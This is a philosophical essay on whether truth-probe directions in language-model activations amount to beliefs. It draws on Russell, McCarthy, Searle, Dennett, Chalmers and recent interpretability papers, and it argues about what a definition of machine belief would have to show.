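# Whether activation directions in neural networks are beliefs, and what a definition of machine belief would require

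## Beliefs, activations and directions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that these lists often differ in a regular way between true and false sentences, and a small classifier, called a probe, can learn the difference. A researcher feeds the model "Paris is in France" and passes the resulting activation to the probe, which outputs a high probability that the sentence is true. The researcher then reports that the model believes Paris is in France. Whether this inference is sound depends partly on what happens in the network and partly on what a belief is, which philosophers have long disputed.

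Researchers often move from activation directions to claims about belief. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of true and false sentences from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and said they wanted a technique for determining whether a model believes a given statement. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on invented documents to implant a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and ran it on pairs of statements about the invented claim. Their "implanted belief rate" is the share of cases in which the probe classified the planted falsehood as true and the original truth as false. They also ran behavioural tests and treated the probe as one of several lines of evidence.

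Other researchers are more guarded. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes, though they also inspect activations because behaviour alone cannot settle the question. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider mapping internal directions onto beliefs too fragile. The terminology is also unsettled. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) has circulated with both "truth directions" and "belief directions" in its subtitle.

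### Propositions and attitudes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief, in the usual philosophical sense, as roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Belief need not involve reflection or doubt; for example, people believe that they have heads. The thing believed is a proposition, which is whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. One person may believe that it will rain tomorrow, while another hopes so and a third only supposes it to work out what would follow.

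Attributing a belief to a system means attributing both a proposition and an attitude towards it, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) builds a research programme on this distinction. Propositional interpretability is the project of explaining an AI system through its attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active in the system is not enough to identify the proposition. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the proposition is also not enough to identify the attitude, since a system that represents an earthquake could believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

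When a model is given "Paris is in France", the content looks easy to identify, since the experimenter typed the sentence in, but the model's attitude to it is harder to establish. A high score on a probe might go with believing the sentence, supposing it, or registering that people often write such things. Philosophers also disagree about what makes any state a belief. Representationalists look for an internal representation in the right role, dispositionalists for a pattern of inclinations to act and react, interpretationists for behaviour we can make sense of by attributing beliefs, and functionalists for characteristic causes and effects. Eliminativists deny that there are beliefs at all.

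### How a transformer turns text into activations

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a philosophy paper that proposes conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how transformers work. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into an initial list of numbers called its embedding. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" comes to carry information about "New". A small feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list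 into a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "aardvark".

Each of these steps adds to the list and leaves what was there in the sum. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets this out as a formula. With some rescaling left aside, and writing h(ℓ) for one token's list after layer ℓ,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is what attention contributes and m(ℓ) is what the feed-forward network contributes after reading the sum so far. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The activation that a truth probe receives is usually the value of this stream at one layer and one token.

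The choice of token matters because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The list of numbers for "Paris" cannot contain anything about the word "France", which comes later in the sentence. The numbers can reflect the whole claim only towards the end of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark ran experiments to find which positions influenced whether the model labelled a statement true or false. For one Llama model, they chose layer 15 at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence.

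### Directions, probes and steering

A real activation has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most of these entries, or neurons, do not track just one property. Peter Hase, an interpretability researcher whom Filan interviewed in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, explained that a network with 784 neurons can represent 1,000 properties by giving each one its own direction and spreading the directions so that they interfere little. To find the direction for stripes in an image model, researchers run pictures with and without stripes through it and train a classifier to separate the two sets of activations. This gives them a direction that measures how stripy a picture is. They look for a truth direction in the same way, using true and false sentences instead of pictures.

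Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the idea with an imaginary model whose activations have only two entries. If the activations of true sentences in such a model average (0.4, 0.3) and those of false sentences average (−0.4, −0.3), subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting averages is the simplest way to find a direction, and Marks and Tegmark found that it classified about as well as more elaborate methods. An activation's score on the direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If "Paris is in France" produces the activation (2, 1), its score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and if "Paris is in Japan" produces (−1, −0.5), its score is −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1.

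To classify a sentence as true or false, a probe usually converts its score s to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This gives 0.90 for France and 0.25 for Japan. Many probes first add a constant, the offset, to the score, and this offset can be wrong even when the direction is right. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain sentences to text in chat format. The offset didn't transfer to the new format, although the direction did, so the study reports differences between scores rather than absolute values. If the chat format lowered every score in the two-dimensional example by 2.5, the France sentence would score −0.3 and the probe's output would be 0.43, which counts as false, even though France would still score 3.3 above Japan.

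In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running, rather than measuring the activation along it, and observes how the output changes. Adding (0.8, 0.6) once to the activation for "Paris is in Japan" raises the sentence's score from −1.1 to −0.1, and adding it four times raises the score to 2.9, above that of the true sentence. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes a real experiment in which researchers multiplied a direction by 1, 2 or 4, added it at every token of a single layer, and then tested the model on a full inventory of items to see how far its responses had moved.

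### What the phrase "belief direction" runs together

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to lose track of what a result is about. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) compares a direction to a slider and points out that researchers use "feature" for both the slider and the position a particular input moves it to. The term "belief direction" has even more meanings.

| | In the Paris example | Does it change with the sentence? | Where it is |
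|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.8, 0.6) | No | A fixed line through the space of activations |
| Score | 2.2 | Yes | In one activation, while the model is running |
| Stored fact | Whatever leads from "Paris" to "France" | No | In the weights, until someone retrains or edits them |
| Probe's output | 0.90 | Yes | Outside the model |

The direction cannot be the belief that Paris is in France. The vector (0.8, 0.6) is the same whether the model is processing "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan" or a recipe for soup. If it were the belief about Paris, there would be equal reason to call it the belief that copper conducts electricity. The direction is more like the scale on a thermometer, which stays the same while the readings change. Some experiments depend on the direction staying fixed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes "belief probes" that the experimenters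 fitted to an unmodified model, froze, and then applied to the activations of several altered versions of it. Because the probe is constant, differences between the versions can appear only in their scores.

One reply is that some directions, unlike a general truth direction, do have a subject matter of their own. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello, along with probes for particular propositions, such as that there is a black tile on square e4. The study of first-person reactions likewise computed a separate direction for each belief to be instilled. But the e4 direction exists whether or not there is a black tile on e4, and it is again the score that varies with the state of the board.

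The score is the better candidate, but it isn't enough on its own, because activations that represent different propositions can have the same score. The activations (2, 1) and (−1, 5) both score 2.2, even if the first comes from the sentence about Paris and the second from one about copper. The score could at most supply the attitude, by marking as true whatever proposition the rest of the activation represents. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag, together with other information, to work out its output. A high score could therefore show at most that the model takes the sentence to be true on that occasion.

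The probe's output is further from being a belief. A researcher can change it by adjusting the probe's offset without changing the model, and nobody would think this changed what the model believes.

Probes of activations do not directly reach stored facts. Beckmann explains how weights can store one, using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and a feed-forward network combines the two into a single feature for the man. When this feature is active, the weights connected to it add *plays basketball* to the residual stream. In the simplest case, the association is a single number in a matrix. Experimenters can also alter such associations. Chalmers recounts how Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, after which it advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the model did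 not mention the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", so the edited association was much narrower than the belief a person would have.

This mechanism doesn't require a truth direction. A network could complete "Paris is in" with "France" every time without having an activation direction that separates true sentences from false ones. It could also have such a direction and give a sentence a high score on it, even when it has stored no relevant information.

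### Occurrent and standing belief

The contrast between a score and a stored fact resembles an older philosophical distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks that plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought. He has the belief occurrently when the thought crosses his mind, and only as a standing, or dispositional, belief the rest of the time. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. He thinks "judgment" may be the better word for the occurrent kind. Beckmann proposes the same mapping and observes that discussions of belief in language models have concentrated on the occurrent kind, which probes can measure.

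Chalmers's larger goal is a "thought logger" that would take the computational facts about an AI system as input and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. His example log for a chess program records, in order, the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log isn't feasible because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the logger would have to record only occurrent attitudes or the most significant ones.

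By this standard a truth probe does little, because it returns one value for one sentence chosen in advance and has no entry for goals or suppositions. The natural language autoencoders introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) look more like a log. One language model turns an activation into a description in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and the descriptions include verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training can make the method worse at some of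 their auditing tasks.

An activation could be an occurrent belief at most, because activations exist only while the computation runs. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, but an idle model has no activations in which to hold that belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the model begins every new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts.

A probe's score on a sentence can still be evidence of a lasting disposition, because the same weights given the same sentence will produce the same score next month, apart from small numerical differences. But this disposition is limited. A person's opinion of plaid comes to mind when he is buying a tie, without anyone reciting it to him. The probe shows only that the model's activation scores high when someone supplies the sentence. It doesn't show whether anything similar happens while the model plans a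 rail journey to Paris.

Within a conversation, some information persists in the earlier text, which the model can re-read, rather than in its activations or weights. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared models that had reached the same prediction by different routes, such as seeing a series of outcomes or reading a summary of them. The models held the answer without the evidence behind it, and each time they recovered how strong that evidence was by re-reading the text. This recovery was crude. Models of 8 to 12 billion parameters treated a summary as equivalent to a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 or 64.

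This makes it harder to say whose belief a score would be. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred degrees of belief from models' answers to differently framed prompts. They found that these degrees of belief changed enough during a single run's reasoning that it sometimes helps to distinguish the beliefs of one running instance from those of the underlying model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that the personas a model adopts also bear on which entity would have the mental states. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Quasi-beliefs are states that an interpreter can attribute to a system based on its behaviour. On views like these, a researcher who reports what "the model" believes from a single probe reading attributes a passing state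 of one run to the weights that every run shares.

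## The objection that a loose definition lowers the standard

A researcher could avoid most of these complications by defining "the model believes p" to mean only that the activation for p scores above zero on the truth direction. It would then no longer matter whether the score belongs to the weights or to one run, or whether it resembles anything in a human head. "Paris is in France" scores 2.2, so under this definition the model indisputably believes that Paris is in France.

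Critics can reply that this makes belief too easy to find. Their objection runs as follows.

1. If someone believes a claim, we can infer that she will act on it in new situations, respond to evidence about it and draw its consequences.
2. Some researchers define a model's beliefs as whatever a truth probe detects.
3. A belief in that sense gives us no grounds for any of those inferences.
4. So when these researchers report that a model believes something, the word gives their claim a force that their evidence has not earned.

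### How far the premises hold

The link between belief and inference is the best supported part of the argument. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. If we think the mouse believes there is a cat to the left, we predict that it will go right. This prediction assumes that the mouse also wants to eat and stay alive, and that it concludes it had better not go left from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left". Dennett argues that ascribing beliefs to a creature is useless for prediction unless we also suppose that it believes what follows from them, because otherwise we could never rule out its doing something stupid. He also ties belief to evidence, since anyone who asserts a claim can expect others to ask for her grounds. Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend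 the idea that language models may have an everyday psychology, also hold that belief requires dispositions to act as well as internal representations.

These inferences are defaults, and they sometimes fail. McCarthy (1979) noted in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a person may think you are thick-headed and be too polite to say so. Dennett allows for creatures that reason well about some subjects and badly about others. These exceptions don't answer the objection, which is that a probe-based definition doesn't provide even default inferences.

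Researchers who hold the definition that the critics attack are harder to find. The "implanted belief rate" of Slocum and colleagues comes close, but they treated it as one measurement among several. Friedman and Duede describe a more considered strategy, in which researchers assume that a belief involves an internal representation that carries information, then search the network for representations that could constitute a belief. On this approach, a probe provides evidence of a belief but doesn't define it. The objection would be fairer if its premise were that researchers sometimes report beliefs when they have only a probe reading. This change weakens the objection only a little, because a reader of such a report can still infer only what follows from the reading.

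The imaginary model with two-entry activations shows how little the stipulated definition requires. Its truth direction is (0.8, 0.6), and "Paris is in France" produces the activation (2, 1). Suppose the later layers use an activation (x, y) only to compute −0.6x + 0.8y, which is −0.4 for this sentence. Subtracting 3.3 times the truth direction changes the activation to (−0.64, −0.98) and lowers its score from 2.2 to −1.1, the score of "Paris is in Japan". But the later layers still compute −0.4, so the model's answers and plans stay the same, even though by the stipulated definition it has stopped believing that Paris is in France.

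Real models may be nothing like this. Experiments can test whether they rely on a truth direction, and those experiments give a researcher more evidence than a probe reading alone. But the critics' premise is only about what the definition guarantees, and they are right about that.

The objection assumes that readers take "believes" in its ordinary sense. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. Models have become far more capable since then, but a familiar word with an unfamiliar definition can still mislead readers.

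### Russell on theft and honest toil

Critics who argue that a loose definition lowers the standard could quote Bertrand Russell (1919), who wrote in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* that the advantages of "postulating" what we want are "the same as the advantages of theft over honest toil". He was discussing irrational numbers, so applying the remark to machine belief is an analogy, and it supports the critics less than it first seems to.

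No fraction has a square of exactly 2. If we divide the positive fractions into those whose squares are less than 2 and those whose squares are greater, the lower class has no largest member and the upper class has no smallest. The fractions 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 get closer to the boundary between them. Mathematicians had assumed that there must be a number at this boundary and had postulated one. Richard Dedekind had made it an axiom that every such gap is filled. Russell objected that the axiom is false for an endless number of series, including the series of fractions.

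Russell instead built the missing numbers out of fractions. He defined a real number as a class of fractions that has no largest member and that includes, along with any fraction in it, every smaller one. The square root of 2 is then the class of all fractions whose squares are less than 2. To multiply two real numbers, Russell multiplied each member of one class by each member of the other and collected the products. If we multiply the class for the square root of 2 by itself in this way, every product is less than 2, and every positive fraction below 2 is one of the products. The result is the class of fractions below 2, which is the real number 2. This proves that the class has the property people wanted from a square root of 2. Russell also showed that the real numbers, defined in this way, have no gaps.

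Russell therefore counted defining as part of the honest toil. He chose his own, rather surprising definition of "real number", under which the real number 1 is the class of all proper fractions. But he refused to assume that something had the properties he needed. By his standard, a researcher can define belief in terms of a probe, but she can't treat the states she has defined as if they guided action or responded to evidence without showing that they do.

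The analogy is limited because mathematicians already had the rules of arithmetic, so they agreed on what they wanted from real numbers, while philosophers disagree about what a state must do to be a belief. We also can't deduce from the definition of a truth direction that its scores affect what a model does. Showing this takes experiments, and a result for one model and one set of sentences may not carry over to others.

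Russell's chapter also contains an example that partly supports the researchers. Mathematicians used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, long before anyone had defined them precisely. They assumed that the usual rules would hold, and the assumption was fruitful. Loose talk of model beliefs could be fruitful in the same way. But Russell thought that needing a new kind of number was not enough to create it, and he defined complex numbers as pairs of real numbers, with a rule of multiplication under which the square of one pair is −1.

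### McCarthy's thermostat

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about loose definitions of belief long before there were language models. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, maintained that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He ascribed only three to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. McCarthy admitted that he was partly being provocative, and that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand how it works.

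McCarthy's standards were stricter than the example suggests. He wrote B(s, p) for the statement that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. If we know how a machine is built, we can define B however we like, so he looked for criteria to separate good definitions from bad ones. The beliefs that B ascribes should include obvious consequences of one another, change reasonably as information comes in and be as consistent as possible. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If it makes assertions, they should be among its beliefs, unless we have reason to give it a goal that involves lying. If two definitions account for the same behaviour, we should prefer the one that ascribes fewer beliefs, so we should ascribe none to a stone.

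A truth probe supplies a predicate of this kind if we let B(s, p) hold whenever the activation for p scores above zero. McCarthy would treat this predicate only as a candidate for belief. His thermostat has a stronger claim, although it does no reasoning, because its beliefs are consistent, come from observing the room, and lead it to switch the heating on or off in line with its goal. The stipulated definition of model belief requires none of these properties, so it would count the two-entry model as a believer even though the score has no effect on what the model does.

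Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought it absurd to claim that thermostats have beliefs. He held that the study of the mind starts from facts like this one: humans have beliefs and thermostats don't. Any theory that denies such facts is, in his view, false. He asked readers to think hard about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which might be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If it did have them, he argued, minds would be everywhere, and a theory of mind could no longer explain how a mind differs from a liver.

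McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never ascribed beliefs to telephones and light switches. He thought we should ascribe beliefs only where doing so is the best way to express what we know about a system, and where the beliefs satisfy criteria like his. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can help explain what it does. A child who hears that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot can work out what the furnace will do. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only counted empty sets and sets with one member, but a number system should still include 0 and 1.

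Searle said openly that he was asserting his starting point without argument, and his list of features is too demanding for ordinary beliefs. Most people's belief that they have a head, for example, is neither anxious nor superstitious. But his worry about scope is harder to dismiss, because we learn little from a definition that almost everything satisfies. The same worry applies to probes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a classifier can usually find a direction that splits a few hundred activations however the experimenter has labelled them. If a separating direction were enough for belief, models would have beliefs corresponding to almost any arbitrary labelling. Testing the probe on new sentences rules out many of these spurious cases, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

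### Dennett's chess computer and the loan of intelligence

Dennett had already tried to avoid the question of real belief. His example was a chess computer so complicated that even its designers could not predict its moves by working through the program. An opponent can predict them better by asking which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and its information about the board. Dennett called anything that we can predict in this way an Intentional system. He wrote that doubts about whether it "really" has beliefs are misplaced, because the definition doesn't require it to. Our predictions will be the same whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots".

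This does little to justify the word "belief" for someone who has only a probe, because Dennett was predicting the behaviour of a whole system. He says explicitly that success in such predictions neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of the system's internal design. Finding a direction that separates true sentences from false ones therefore doesn't show that the model behaves like a believer, and a model that behaves as though it believes that Paris is in France may not store that belief along a certain direction.

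Dennett also distinguished two senses of possessing information. A sheik who owns the *Encyclopedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its information only in a weak sense. The chess computer must possess information in a stronger sense, because it uses the information to choose its moves. If a network computed a truth score that no later layer used, it would possess that information only in the weak sense.

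A theorist who calls some event in a brain or a machine a signal or a message assumes that something else can read it. Dennett called this taking out a "loan of intelligence". To repay the loan, the theorist must find the reader and explain how it works without assuming another intelligent reader inside it. A researcher who calls a direction a truth signal takes out the same kind of loan. To repay it, she would have to identify the later parts of the network that respond to the score and work out what they do with it. Dennett considered such loans the most promising way to study internal design, as long as someone eventually repaid them.

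### McDermott's renaming test

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about his own field in a 1976 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He called the problem "wishful mnemonics", which Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, summarised as programmers naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do rather than what the parts did. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

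*Truly Part of You*, an essay that discusses McDermott's paper, applies the test to a program that represents "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between a node called HAPPINESS and one called STATE-OF-MIND. When STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program no longer seems to know much about happiness.

We can do the same with a paper about probes by replacing "belief" with "G0034" throughout. "After training, G0034 was positive for more of the planted claims" is still an interesting result. "G0034 is positive, so the model will use the planted temperature when it writes a recipe" clearly needs further evidence, but a reader might not have noticed this if the sentence had said "the model believes it" instead of "G0034 is positive".

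The renaming test is a weaker objection to probes than to the programs of the 1970s. The HAPPINESS node contained only a name that a programmer had typed. A truth direction still separates true sentences from false ones after we rename it, and no programmer put it there. That separation needs explaining whatever we call the direction, and McDermott's "until proven innocent" allows the explanation that the direction plays part of the role of a belief.

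### Defences of the loose usage

Many researchers find such objections to wording tiresome. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, published in January 2026, is a comic dialogue about them. A speaker who studies how language models make medical decisions mentions the models' "reported beliefs", and someone in the audience objects to the word. The speaker offers "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors", but each meets a new objection. By the end, one audience member is objecting that the word "internal" assumes an inside, and the talk runs out of time before the speaker can properly present any findings.

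A serious defence of the speaker is that decision theorists already use "belief" for a probability distribution without implying an inner life. Hullman wrote in the comments that she had never seen anyone object to this usage for idealised rational agents, but added that she wasn't recommending casual talk of model beliefs.

But in decision theory the distribution helps determine what the agent does. Suppose a bet costs £8 and pays £10 if Paris is in France. An agent that cares only about money and gives the claim a probability of 0.90 expects to gain £1, so it accepts. At a probability of 0.43 it would expect to lose £3.70, so it refuses. In the two-entry model, the change to chat format would lower the probe's output from 0.90 to 0.43, but that wouldn't show that the model would refuse the bet. A probe's output lies between 0 and 1, but it can be a belief in the decision theorist's sense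 only if it helps determine what the model chooses. Hullman's speaker had better evidence than a probe alone provides, because the study compared the probabilities that models reported with the decisions they made. One commenter likened this to John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, which tried to infer the decision model behind Harold Zurcher's engine replacements from what he did, without asking him.

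Hullman's speaker also argues that human beliefs are no more consistent than a model's. The beliefs that researchers elicit from people depend on the method they use, and what people report doesn't always explain what they decide. A commenter suggested that, arguably, humans don't have beliefs either. Human inconsistency is a good reason not to demand perfect stability from a model, but we should still demand evidence. Dennett bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. We make countless predictions like this about people and most of them succeed, so we can overlook a good deal of inconsistency. A probe reading has no such record until someone tests whether it predicts what the model does. Dennett also thought that as we discover more irrationality in a system, predicting its behavior from its beliefs becomes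 more cumbersome, and eventually we do better to study how it works.

Another defence is that a stipulation is harmless if researchers label it, as Sutradhar and Roger did with "believes". Russell himself kept speaking of fractions as greater or less than 1, although strictly the fraction 1/1 and the whole number 1 are different. He thought pedantry was unnecessary as long as everyone understood the difference.

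Some readers may misunderstand a loose definition of "belief". One of Hullman's commenters compared the dispute to biology, where people say that an organ was "designed" for a purpose and nobody takes this to imply a designer. Another replied that such language had caused a lot of trouble in explaining evolution to sceptics. Most people will read a headline or summary that leaves out the definition in the paper's introduction. Researchers who define the term can also still draw conclusions that only its ordinary meaning would support, which was McDermott's main fear. The loose usage is harmless only if they keep to their definition when they interpret their results.

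The most carefully defined of these labels is quasi-belief, which Chalmers ascribes to any system whose behaviour can be interpreted, on a suitable scheme, as that of a believer. Interpretationists treat this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether language models have real beliefs. Unlike the probe-based definition, his keeps the connection between belief and action. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be most helpful, and quasi-desires to be helpful, then other things being equal it will give that solution.

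Chalmers accepts that a system can easily qualify as having quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, treats such permissiveness as a reason to reject interpretationism, because the theory ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. This objection does not apply to Chalmers, because he does not claim that quasi-beliefs are mental states.

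Another objection is that "quasi-" only moves the problem to the words "behaviour" and "interpretable" in the definition, which we learned to use for people and animals. If "belief" needs a prefix when we apply it to a machine, perhaps "behaviour" does too, and then someone will have to define quasi-behaviour. "Behaviour" is easy to defend, because it can simply refer to the text the model produces, which anyone can inspect. "Interpretable" is harder to defend, because we can interpret any text in indefinitely many ways, for instance as a believer's sincere answers or as an actor's lines. The definition therefore depends on which schemes of interpretation count as suitable. If a single instruction can reverse what a model seems to believe, it isn't obvious that the believer is the better interpretation. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough for many ascriptions of belief to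 work, even if others fail. That may be so, but it is a claim about how models behave, and the prefix doesn't support it.

Switching from "belief" to "quasi-belief" doesn't help someone whose evidence is a probe. Quasi-belief is defined by behaviour, so a high score on a truth direction doesn't establish a quasi-belief any more than it establishes a belief. Chalmers uses the term to withhold judgement about whether a model has real beliefs, but readers may take "the model has quasi-beliefs" to mean that it has no real ones, which would need a separate argument.

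The ordinary standard for belief may also be less demanding than critics assume. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical reply to attempts to explain away the apparent mentality of language models, argues that our everyday practice of attributing mental states gives us some reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to these models, provided that we understand such states in metaphysically undemanding terms. On this view, belief never required consciousness or a rich inner life, and critics who insist on them have raised the standard.

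However, the objection as stated above requires only action, responsiveness to evidence and inference, which people look for when they ascribe beliefs to one another in everyday life. They do this based on what others say and do, without reading activations. Findings about how a model produces its answers could overturn the support that this practice gives for ascribing beliefs to the model.

### What would earn the word

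A researcher can still define belief in terms of activations, and can even keep the probe at the centre of her definition, provided that she shows, as Russell did, that the things she has defined have the properties she wants from them. She must first say which properties those are. If "the model believes p" is meant to imply that the model will rely on p in tasks where nobody mentions p, she should say so before she runs the tests, and a model must be able to fail them. Greater accuracy at sorting true sentences from false ones would not be enough, since a score that the rest of the network does not use could also sort them accurately.

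A researcher may find that only some of the inferences hold. If changing the score changes the model's answers to direct questions but not its plans, then the score is a good basis for predicting answers but a poor one for predicting plans. She could still call the state a belief if she told her readers which predictions it supports.

McCarthy knew that more than one predicate B(s, p) might satisfy his criteria for a given machine, so he proposed to ascribe a belief only where all the reasonably good predicates agreed. His approach suggests a similar precaution for probes, since two probes might do equally well on every sentence whose truth we know and then disagree about a new one. A researcher with no independent reason to prefer one of them should not report that the model believes the new sentence just because the probe she trained gave it a high score.

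## What theories of belief require beyond stored information

If a probe reading is not enough to establish belief, a researcher needs to know what else to show. One way to find out is to examine things that carry information but have no beliefs, such as tracks in the snow or a dictionary. We can learn from the tracks that a wolf crossed a field last night, and from the dictionary that Paris is the capital of France.

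One quick argument for machine belief is that language models know many facts, and whoever knows a fact believes it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reply that we may be learning about the world from a model without the model knowing anything, as we learn from a dictionary or from animal tracks in snow. Finding a truth direction doesn't rule this out, because tracks also differ in regular ways depending on what made them, and a probe could be reading activations the way a tracker reads tracks.

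### Truth as a standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world. They think belief requires more, because imagining also represents the world. Someone who imagines she is head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't, but someone who believes it does, even if the belief makes her more confident in the kitchen. On their account, belief differs from imagination because its standard of correctness is truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls views of this kind normativism. Such views give one necessary condition for belief, so they are compatible with most other theories of what belief is.

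The difficulty for language models comes from how developers train them:

1. The standard of correctness for a state depends on what the state is supposed to do.
2. In a model trained only to predict text, internal states are supposed to help predict text.
3. A state can do that well even if what it represents is false.
4. So truth is not the standard of correctness for these states, and none of them is a belief.

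The third step applies even to a model that has built an internal picture of the world. A simple but inaccurate picture might predict the training text better than an accurate one, and the inaccurate picture would then be doing what it is supposed to do.

Hofweber and colleagues think other kinds of training could supply the missing standard. Developers often fine-tune a model using people's ratings of its answers, and if the raters reward truthfulness, the model's states may acquire the function of being true. Connecting the model to a camera could have a similar effect by making its states respond to what is in front of the camera. Developers could also select the original training text for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

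The argument also counts against human beliefs. Natural selection favored our ancestors for leaving descendants, and true beliefs were only a means to that. If tracking the truth could still become a function of brains, we need a reason why it can't become a function of text predictors. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that representing physics is an efficient way to predict a physics textbook. A partial reason for treating the cases differently is that an animal wrong about where a cliff ends usually suffers for it, while a text predictor does better by predicting popular myths where people tend to repeat them. But this difference is one of degree and varies with the subject.

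The view also has an odd consequence for duplicates. Suppose two companies train the same architecture on the same files in the same order, with the same random numbers. One company chose the files because they were true, and the other took them from an old hard drive without looking. The two models have identical weights and will behave identically, but on this view only the first has states that are supposed to be true. A defender can reply that functions often depend on history, and that a stone shaped like a key isn't supposed to open anything. That may be right about functions, but it makes this part of the concept useless for prediction, and the main complaint against loose definitions was that they don't support the predictions we expect from the word "belief".

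Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise doubts about the remedies. Human raters reward what they take to be true, so if they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour that answer. Similarly, a camera shows how things look, which may differ from how they are. They note that philosophers have the same worries about human perception. They conclude cautiously that models trained only on text do not generally have beliefs, while the other kinds might well have them.

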